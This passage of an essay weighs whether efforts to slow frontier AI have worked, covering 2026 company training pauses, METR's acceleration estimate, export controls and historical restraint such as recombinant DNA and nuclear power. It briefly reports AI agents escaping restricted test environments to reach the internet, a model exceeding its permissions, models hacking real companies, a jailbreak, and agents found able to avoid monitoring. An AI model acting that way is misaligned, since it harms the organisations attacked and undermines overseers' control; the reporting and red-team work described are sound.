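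Legislation has also been slow compared with AI progress. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and SB-53, a fairly light law, and questions the expectation that binding rules will take less than one. AI capabilities can change a lot in that time. METR tracks them with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, reports that the time horizon originally doubled every seven months but has doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models. Over the 34 months that California needed, it would grow about 30-fold at the original rate and more than 800-fold at the faster one. The post warns that the trend may partly reflect the tasks METR chose.

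Advocates have also stopped laws that would have made slowing AI harder. In 2025 the US Congress considered a moratorium that would have kept states from regulating AI. Child safety campaigners, state officials, artists and AI safety groups defeated it together. Defeating it didn't slow AI either, but if it had passed, SB-53 and the RAISE Act might have had little effect, and states couldn't now pass stricter laws.

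The most forceful government action so far came through export controls rather than any of these laws. On a Friday in June 2026, the Trump administration used them to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *AI #173*. The administration cited a jailbreak of Fable that Amazon had told it about, and complained that Amodei hadn't taken the matter seriously enough. By Monday, Anthropic's representatives were in Washington trying to have the models restored.

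This showed that the US government can take a frontier model out of use within hours using powers it already has. It is much weaker evidence on whether campaigners can slow AI, since the dispute concerned one company's safeguards. It doesn't seem to have stopped development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training an unreleased model in July, a second in August or September and a third in September or October.

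### Chips and electricity

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to keep a technological and military lead, so officials never defined success as slowing AI development worldwide.

There is some evidence that export controls have hurt AI companies in China. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But in January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. It had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules, which the US government later tightened to cover those chips. The case supports both sides of the argument about export controls, because chips were a real constraint but DeepSeek found ways to do more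 with fewer of them.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Even if the controls caused that entire gap, they would have set Chinese developers back by roughly a year at most. But part of the gap must come from America's head start, its larger investments and its companies' efforts to stop rivals from copying their models' answers. And because American companies build the most advanced models, a delay in China doesn't slow progress at the frontier.

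Export controls could still help slow AI indirectly, by making American companies less afraid to wait. In thezvi's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills that would tighten chip controls. If Congress accepts this argument, people working on compute policy will have made a slowdown easier to defend, though they won't have caused one.

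Electricity is the other supply limit. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. The pause couldn't have slowed frontier AI development in 2026, because data centres still waiting for approval couldn't have trained that year's models. It might do so from 2027 if it lasts and companies can't find power elsewhere. METR's researchers saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for training would block progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but they said they weren't confident about this.

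### What the companies held back in 2026

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases in which somebody actually stopped doing something.

| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Growing risks from developing and testing models internally |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | To meet stricter safety standards first |
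| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in August | To improve alignment and security |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained access to the internet |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended, announced 28 September | The model exceeded its permissions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of alignment and security |

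In August OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the announcement, and its headline suggests that Meta was speeding up at the time. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after the announcement.

The September pause was shorter but broader, since it also covered internal use. OpenAI used the time to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents tried to escape from restricted research environments and found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a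 widely used data-compression tool, and attackers could have used it against many other organisations. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training.

OpenAI's systems were presumably safer afterwards, but the pause probably didn't delay the frontier by the full 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and The Indian Express reported that Anthropic was also training a stronger internal model at about that time. If Anthropic was level with OpenAI or slightly ahead, the pause set OpenAI back somewhat in the race and left the frontier roughly where it would have been.

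When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept customers from using a model that exceeded its permissions. Whether this slowed development depends on how OpenAI uses the model internally and how many people it moved from building the next model to repairing this one, neither of which is public.

Anthropic's delay is longer and affects pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no incident prompted the company to act. He has said Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters,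 which makes the models harder to steal.

The same article mentions a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. The delay so far has therefore set Anthropic back by at most six weeks. If experiments during the wait help Anthropic train the next model more efficiently, the model could be finished only three or four weeks late.

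Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The question is reasonable because Anthropic had completed three internal models since July and, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Others replied that a fake pause would gain the company little and that an employee would probably expose it. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but the decision could still have been real and happened to come at a convenient time.

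The staff moves could slow Anthropic more than the six weeks. If about 150 people move in total, that is 5% of a company of 3,000. But if only 12% of the staff are researchers, the same share as in its job advertisements, 150 people is equivalent to more than 40% of the researchers. The first people to move were engineers working on capabilities, so the real effect is probably between these two figures, and it could last well beyond January. However, AI does a growing part of this research, so losing a tenth of the people may slow progress by less than a tenth.

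### How fast AI advanced in the same period

While the companies were announcing these delays, METR was measuring Anthropic's progress from inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

One estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi quotes the people who made the estimate as warning that the true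 figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

In October 2025, public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Over the following year, AI development seems to have moved faster than ever at the company that now talks most about slowing down.

METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls, where users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's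 speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

The main estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

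Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible and even serves the aim of slowing AI, but the removal leaves the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

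The trend is steadier among publicly available models. Epoch AI's own figures show the best score on its index rising by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to the start of September 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. These figures give little sign that the pace has slowed or doubled. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says the acceleration is visible only when the companies' unreleased models are included. If so, delaying releases does little to slow development, because the companies already use the models that speed up research internally.

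This evidence doesn't prove that the 2026 delays failed, because AI could have advanced even faster without them. METR's data also came from Anthropic, which hadn't taken part in OpenAI's pauses, and METR's team left the company on 29 October, before the longest delay began.

The delays may simply be too short to show up. Suppose Anthropic's progress stopped completely for six weeks in a year when it would otherwise have been 1.9 times the old rate. The average for the year would be

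1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7

which is well inside METR's confidence interval. On Epoch's index, six weeks of progress at 14 points a year comes to 1.6 points. Nobody could reliably distinguish that from ordinary variation between one release and the next. OpenAI's two pauses last about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, so they would be even harder to detect.

The delays are also small compared with the acceleration. At twice its old rate, Anthropic would need three weeks to make the progress that used to take six. A company that doubled its speed and then stopped for six weeks would still finish the year far ahead of its old trend.

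### Why the companies delayed

Advocates had spent more than three years asking AI companies to slow down before any of these delays, but the companies had more immediate reasons to delay than this advocacy.

The most obvious was a series of security incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, and in September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's August pause came about four weeks after the first of these disclosures. Its September pause was a response to a configuration error that let a research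 model onto the internet.

Incidents explain OpenAI's September pause well, and advocacy seems to have had at most a small part in it. A company with no interest in AI safety might also have paused, just as a bank that discovers an intruder in its network takes systems offline without campaigners persuading it to.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei says no incident caused it. Evidence about the speed of progress was probably one influence. The first reason Amodei gives for slowing down in his September essay is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. On the day of METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised new steps to strengthen safety and security as AI keeps improving quickly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)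 reproduces his post. Amodei announced the delay less than four weeks after the post. Ajeya Cotra of METR had also said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. People who measure AI progress may therefore have done as much to cause this delay as campaigners did.

Pressure from staff may also have slowed AI. More than a thousand employees signed the July 2026 letter about pacing, and skilled AI workers are hard to replace. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that, according to 80,000 Hours, halted the company's use of AI for military targeting. That success didn't last, as Google has since agreed to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes. The 2026 letter didn't ask the companies to slow down, so it is hard to link it to a particular delay.

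Politics may have influenced the timing. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. One of StanislavKrym's commenters found it suspicious that six weeks would take Anthropic to about the time the new Congress meets. A company that expects regulation has a reason to show restraint first. Advocates could reasonably claim part of the credit for such restraint, since they helped make regulation more likely.

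They have a stronger claim to credit for the conditions that made companies more willing to slow down. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found ways for agents to avoid monitoring, grew out of the AI safety field. So did the idea of holding a model back until it meets a safety standard. Amodei says he was already working on AI's risks in 2016. Without people who had worried about these risks for years, a company might well have repaired its security and carried on, and it would have been less likely to delay its next model when nothing had gone wrong.

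But that history also helped create the companies, which is a version of Habryka's objection. If the safety movement takes credit for Anthropic's six-week delay, it should probably also take some responsibility for Anthropic's doubled speed, which could easily outweigh the delay.

Setting that aside, a rough calculation shows how much the delays could be worth to the case for advocacy. The share to credit is

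(chance of the delay with the movement − chance without it) × length of the delay

Suppose OpenAI's 11-day pause in September had a 95% chance of happening with the movement and an 80% chance without it. The movement would then get credit for 15% of the 11 days, or less than two days. If Anthropic's six-week delay had a 60% chance with the movement and a 10% chance without it, the movement would get credit for half of it, or 21 days. The total is about 23 days. If frontier AI development is delayed by that full amount, 600 safety researchers gain 37 researcher-years.

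If 120 advocates had each worked for three years, they would have given up 360 researcher-years, and these two delays would make up for about a tenth of that loss. If a late year of research is five times as valuable as an early one, the delays would make up for about half. The probabilities are invented. The calculation also overstates the advocates' effect by giving them all the credit that belongs to the movement, but understates it by leaving out the other delays and anything that laws or better-prepared governments may achieve later. Most advocates would say that those later effects were their main goal.

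The simplest way to get better evidence would be to compare a company's planned training dates, recorded in advance, with the actual ones. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect these dates if their access allowed it, and could also check whether computers reserved for a delayed run sat idle or were used for other capabilities work. thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report. If Congress also asked for the training schedules, it could find out how much of the six weeks was a real delay.

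## What attempts to slow other technologies achieved

Nobody has yet held back frontier AI for long enough to show how often such attempts succeed, so anyone estimating a campaigner's chance of success has to rely on past attempts to slow other technologies. Those attempts are also evidence about the objection that nobody can stop a useful technology at all.

### How researchers chose their cases

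Grace listed about ten technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had pursued far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes familiar examples, such as nuclear power and human cloning, and obscure ones, such as vaccines against strep A. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

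AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to study cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then investigated three promising ones: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more that they hadn't investigated, including airships and land mines.

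*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed or dropped for almost any reason. One is a bomb Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima but was never built. Another is the mechanised sawmill, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned it. Some of Maas's explanations are doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries seem a more likely cause.

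All three collections start from technologies that somebody held back, so they mostly leave out failed attempts, and you can't use them to estimate how often attempts succeed. Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that treaties failed to stop, but they forget the ones nobody built or assume those weapons would never have worked. Both biases are probably real, and nobody knows which is larger.

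### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the result into living *E. coli*, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg held off because he couldn't be certain his staff would be safe. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had made such experiments much easier.

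Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

Everyone complied with the pause in recombinant DNA work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended that the work resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. They required airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous experiments, and some experiments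 had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines without legislation because it funded most of the research and could withhold the money.

The danger turned out to be minimal. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists did hundreds of millions of these experiments in the following decades without incident. The pause therefore delayed the technology slightly and removed little danger. But it did improve laboratory safety. Scientists had been moving into the field from disciplines without a tradition of handling microbes safely, and *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that the physical precautions would have been useful anyway. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence came in, and by 2015 the rules restricted very little.

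This is the precedent closest to threshold-based pacing, because scientists stopped specific experiments until they had safeguards for them. But Berg doubts that the same approach would work on later disputes, which often involve commercial interests or deep ethical conflict. He thinks it succeeded because the researchers raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. AI researchers also raised the alarm themselves, but many now work for companies that make money from the technology. Even in 1975 the agreement was shaky, and James Watson and Stanley Cohen voted against the conference's recommendations although both had signed the 1974 letter.

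### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and over the next few years dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, which means producing a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, but the United States has never passed a federal ban.

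Almost thirty years after Dolly the sheep, there is no verified case of a cloned child. A few groups claimed success in the early 2000s but offered no evidence. The difficulty of the procedure at first explained much of the lack of cases, but it has been a weaker explanation since 2018, when Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys. Public revulsion, the danger to the child and a lack of customers probably matter more, since most people who want children have other ways to have them.

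The restraint has kept children from being born with the defects common in cloned animals, but it hasn't made human cloning much safer. The limited progress on safety came from animal research, which the bans allowed to continue.

People can break such a norm, as happened with human gene editing, a neighbouring technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court sent him to prison. His punishment may have deterred others, but the babies had already been born. A violation of this kind harms a few people, whereas one powerful AI system might endanger everyone. For this reason, Korzekwa (2023) warns in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that restraint as successful as that on nuclear power might still not be enough.

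### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes viruses deadlier or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

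The longer pause followed a series of accidents. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The decision halted about twenty projects, although the NIH later let roughly half continue. Funding became available again in December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing each risky proposal in advance.

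This pause delayed some research. It is hard to say whether it made the research safer, because only a handful of projects went through the new review, and neither the pause nor the review covered work paid for by companies or other governments. The definition of which research was covered also left room for argument. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause didn't apply to bat coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund in Wuhan, and people still dispute that decision. The policy was still unsettled in May 2025, when President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

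### Nuclear power, and the harm that restraint can do

Countries with access to much the same technology have limited their use of nuclear power to very different degrees. The table draws on AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) and, for Sweden's vote, the Tony Blair Institute.

| Country | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | The government chose nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate | About 70% of electricity |
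| United States | Protesters blocked single plants, and regulators kept tightening safety rules | Only two reactors completed out of those begun after 1978 |
| Germany | The government chose a phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 | Last plants closed in April 2023 |
| Italy | Voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011 | All four plants closed by 1990 |
| Sweden | Voters chose a gradual phase-out in 1980 | Still over 40% of electricity |

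Sweden's result shows that winning a referendum doesn't guarantee that reactors will close. In the United States, opponents never won a national vote, but reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Some of the extra cost came from rules that changed during construction. Korzekwa adds that when companies built fewer reactors, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. That kept nuclear power expensive, which discouraged further building.

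Critics conclude that this restraint has killed people. AI Impacts estimates what the United States would gain by moving 20% of its electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. Coal causes around 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, so the change would save

800 × (25 − 0.03) ≈ 20,000 lives a year

Replacing coal with nuclear power would also save about $16 billion a year if better regulation made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Replacing natural gas instead would save around 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money. Research cited by AI Impacts found that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths each year, while the lower risk of accidents and the smaller amount of waste were worth only $0.2 billion.

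Defenders of caution can reply that nuclear power may never have been as cheap as its supporters claim. The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, describes how the Bush and Blair governments launched reactor programmes after hearing that new designs would cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, far less than existing designs cost to build. This weakens the American estimate of money lost, but it doesn't justify Germany's decision to close reactors it had already paid for.

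A better reply is that giving up nuclear power was deadly because people burned coal and gas instead. Slowing AI would postpone its benefits, including new medicines, but people could keep using the AI systems they already have. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, whereas the people who want to slow AI fear extinction. Too little caution would be far worse than too much if they are right about the danger, but if they are wrong, they could be making a mistake like the one made with nuclear power.

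Restraint on nuclear power is now weakening in the United States, partly because of AI. Technology companies that need electricity for data centres are among the main backers of new reactors, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The paper warns that communities that bear all the risks and see little of the economic benefit won't accept the plants. They can object on those grounds without an exaggerated fear of radiation.

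### Conditions for lasting restraint

Four conditions might help restraint last: visible harm, few producers, compliance that is easy to check and a weak profit motive. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Technology | How long restraint lasted | Visible harm | Few producers | Easy to check | Weak profit motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months, then rules | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in 1974 |
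| Human cloning | Since 1997 | In animals | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research | Three years, then reviews | Laboratory accidents | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Since 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Frontier AI | Not yet known | Some | Yes, for now | Partly | No |

The two pauses on biological research met most of the conditions and still ended quickly, but their organisers had always meant them to be temporary. With only four cases, any pattern could also be a coincidence.

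AI's harms have become easier to see since AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. An accident can change policy without killing many people, as Fukushima did in Germany. But the reaction is hard to direct. Korzekwa observes that much of the public took Chernobyl as an argument against having any reactors, when it was a good argument for designing them responsibly.

Only a few companies build frontier AI, which should make restraint easier, but their rivals are months behind and many researchers have already built careers in the field. Norms among scientists seem to work best before a field reaches this stage. For decades a taboo kept most climate scientists from studying geoengineering, until Paul Crutzen, a prominent chemist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. A few respected people can evidently do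 a lot to maintain or end a taboo.

Checking compliance with a slowdown is harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor under construction is easy to see, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors would at least know where to look. Without inspection, even a formal ban can fail, as it did when the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the treaty banning them.

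Judged by profit alone, AI looks like the hardest of these technologies to slow. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, but AI companies can sell nearly every version they build. Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world, but it isn't clear who could charge for it. He considers this difficulty in capturing value the biggest reason to doubt that people in his three cases were resisting a strong temptation at all.

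Regulators' incentives are more encouraging for people who want to slow AI. Regulators get blamed when they approve something that goes wrong, but rarely when they block something good. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first came only after regulators had approved several vaccines. An AI regulator with the power to block models would probably have the same reason to be cautious. It might then slow AI more than legislators intended, and could also hold back models that would have done good.

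### From precedents to probabilities

Maas's working list has grown to about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need checking. We can't use it to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the attempts. A total of 160 successes would be a success rate of 50% if there had been 320 attempts, but 1% if there had been 16,000.

Nuclear weapons are one of the few technologies for which historians have a fair idea of how many countries considered building them. Maas reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they started or considered, but nine countries have nuclear weapons today. A similar abandonment rate among AI developers might not prevent superintelligence, because a single developer that carried on might still build it.

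Italy has gone more than thirty years without generating nuclear power, and that example alone refutes the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Anyone who put the chance of slowing AI at almost zero because of that claim should raise their estimate. How far to raise it depends mostly on facts about AI itself, such as whether inspectors can tell what a data centre is doing and how much money companies would have to give up.

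## How one person can compare the career paths

Headcounts and past campaigns give only averages. Someone choosing a job needs to know what would change if they took it. Besides the good that success would do, its present likelihood and how far they would raise it, they have to estimate the harm they might cause. For work that buys time, the simplest unit is a day of delay to dangerous AI:

expected delay = (Δp × days gained if the work succeeds) − (Δb × days lost if it backfires)

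Δp is again how much the person raises the chance of success, and Δb is how much they raise the chance of a backfire, such as a scandal that blocks a law that would otherwise have passed. The person can then compare the expected delay with the break-even delay, which is 1.8 days for someone who could instead do five years of average research in a field of 1,000 people.

### A legislative aide's choice

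A former legislative aide might have two job offers, one from a safety research team and one from a group campaigning for a law that would let a regulator hold back dangerous models. If the law would delay dangerous AI by a year, she would need to raise the chance of that delay by half a percentage point to reduce risk as much as an average safety researcher does in five years. If the law would delay it by only 30 days, she would need to raise the chance by six percentage points.

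Someone who would be ten times as productive as the average safety researcher would have to raise the chance of a national law by ten times as much to justify leaving research. That is 5 percentage points if the law would delay AI by one year, and 60 points if it would delay AI by 30 days. Hardly anyone can raise the chance by 60 points, so an exceptional researcher should leave only for work that might cause a long delay.

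The aide can't measure half a percentage point. If one such campaign in five succeeds, she would have to compare roughly 100,000 campaigns that employed someone like her with 100,000 that didn't before so small an effect stood out from chance. But she can split the estimate into parts and discuss each with people who know the legislature. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress seriously considers the bill within five years, a 10% chance that her work then decides whether it passes, and a 40% chance that the law, once passed, delays dangerous AI by a year:

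0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.8%

An extra 0.8% chance of a year's delay is worth 2.9 days, so she should campaign.

It's easy to forget the last of those factors, but an AI law could pass without addressing the danger. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives an example from the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase.

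The table shows how easily the answer changes. Each row alters the original guesses only in the way described.

| What changes | Expected delay from campaigning | Break-even delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 days | 1.8 days | Campaigning |
| Her work has a 5% chance of deciding the vote, not 10% | 1.5 days | 1.8 days | Research |
| The law delays AI by six months, not a year | 1.5 days | 1.8 days | Research |
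| She adds a 0.5% chance of a backlash that costs a year | 1.1 days | 1.8 days | Research |
| She would be twice as productive as the average researcher | 2.9 days | 3.7 days | Research |
| She would spend two of the five years retraining | 2.9 days | 1.1 days | Campaigning |
| She would have to retrain, and has a 5% chance of deciding the vote | 1.5 days | 1.1 days | Campaigning |

Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance of deciding a vote from a 10% chance, so this method can't settle a close case, but it's better at ruling options out. If the aide finds that she would have to raise the chance of a law by 30 percentage points, she can stop considering that campaign. If the two options are within a factor of three or four of each other, she should probably choose the job she would do better.

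### What happens if she says no

These figures are right only if nobody would do the work if the aide turned it down, but the campaign group would presumably hire its second choice. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without her. If the second choice had a 7% chance of deciding the vote, the aide would add only three percentage points to that chance, and her expected delay would fall from 2.9 days to 0.9.

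That seems to favour research, but the comparison should allow for replacement in both jobs. If the research team would otherwise hire somebody 80% as productive, the aide adds one researcher-year in five years, and her break-even delay falls from 1.8 days to about nine hours.

The people the aide displaces will do other work. If the campaign's second choice becomes a good researcher instead, the aide has indirectly added someone to the research field by joining the campaign. Nobody can trace these effects very far, but she can ask each employer how much better she is than the next candidate and whether the job would otherwise stay empty.

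The answers probably differ between fields. 80,000 Hours has heard that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find great candidates, because advocacy has no established fellowships like those for researchers. A good applicant may therefore be harder to replace in advocacy, although there are few jobs. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, the projects would take about four to seven and a half years to finish, so a capable recruit could make projects happen years earlier.

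### Cheap tests of fit

Personal fit is how well a person is likely to perform in a job compared with others who do it. It affects Δp and the chance of doing harm, and a person can learn something about it before committing to a career.

Engineers who want to do safety research can test themselves by trying to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, a rough test that 80,000 Hours attributes to Google DeepMind's team. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. These tests are several years old, and AI agents can now do much of this programming, so passing with their help shows less about an applicant than passing did then.

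A would-be advocate can volunteer for a campaign in the evenings, or publish short articles and see whether anyone outside the field reads them. 80,000 Hours says 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new policy area in Washington. Good advocates can predict how an audience will react, so before each meeting with a legislator's assistant, a beginner could write down the objections they expect and check afterwards whether they were right.

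A small example shows what a test can be worth. Suppose a person could do five researcher-years of good as a researcher. As a campaigner, they have an even chance of doing 12 or nothing, which averages 6. If they choose now, they should campaign. If they first spend three months on a test that reveals which kind of campaigner they are, they can go back to research if the result is bad. That raises the average to

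(0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5) × 0.95 ≈ 8.1

where 0.95 is the share of the five years left after the test. If the test is right only 70% of the time, the average is about 6.4, barely better than choosing without it. A test has to be fairly accurate to be worth three months, but a week of volunteering can be worthwhile even if it reveals less.

These tests mostly measure skill. Someone might be very good at getting meetings with legislators and still persuade them to pass a bad law.

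### How unequal is talent?

The 2022 essay on buying time by Larsen and colleagues rests partly on the view that talent for buying time is spread more evenly than talent for alignment research. They concluded that most researchers would do more good by gaining time for the exceptional few than by working beside them. They suggested trying alignment research for 6 to 12 months, after which they thought it is often easy to see whether someone has a reasonable chance of being exceptional. In their view, people who have that chance should stay in alignment research, and the others should move to buying time.

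Larsen and colleagues allowed for exceptions. They thought the hardest ways of buying time, such as designing a really convincing test for dangerous behaviour, might depend more on rare talent than straightforward interpretability experiments do. They also said people can do more harm than good in either line of work.

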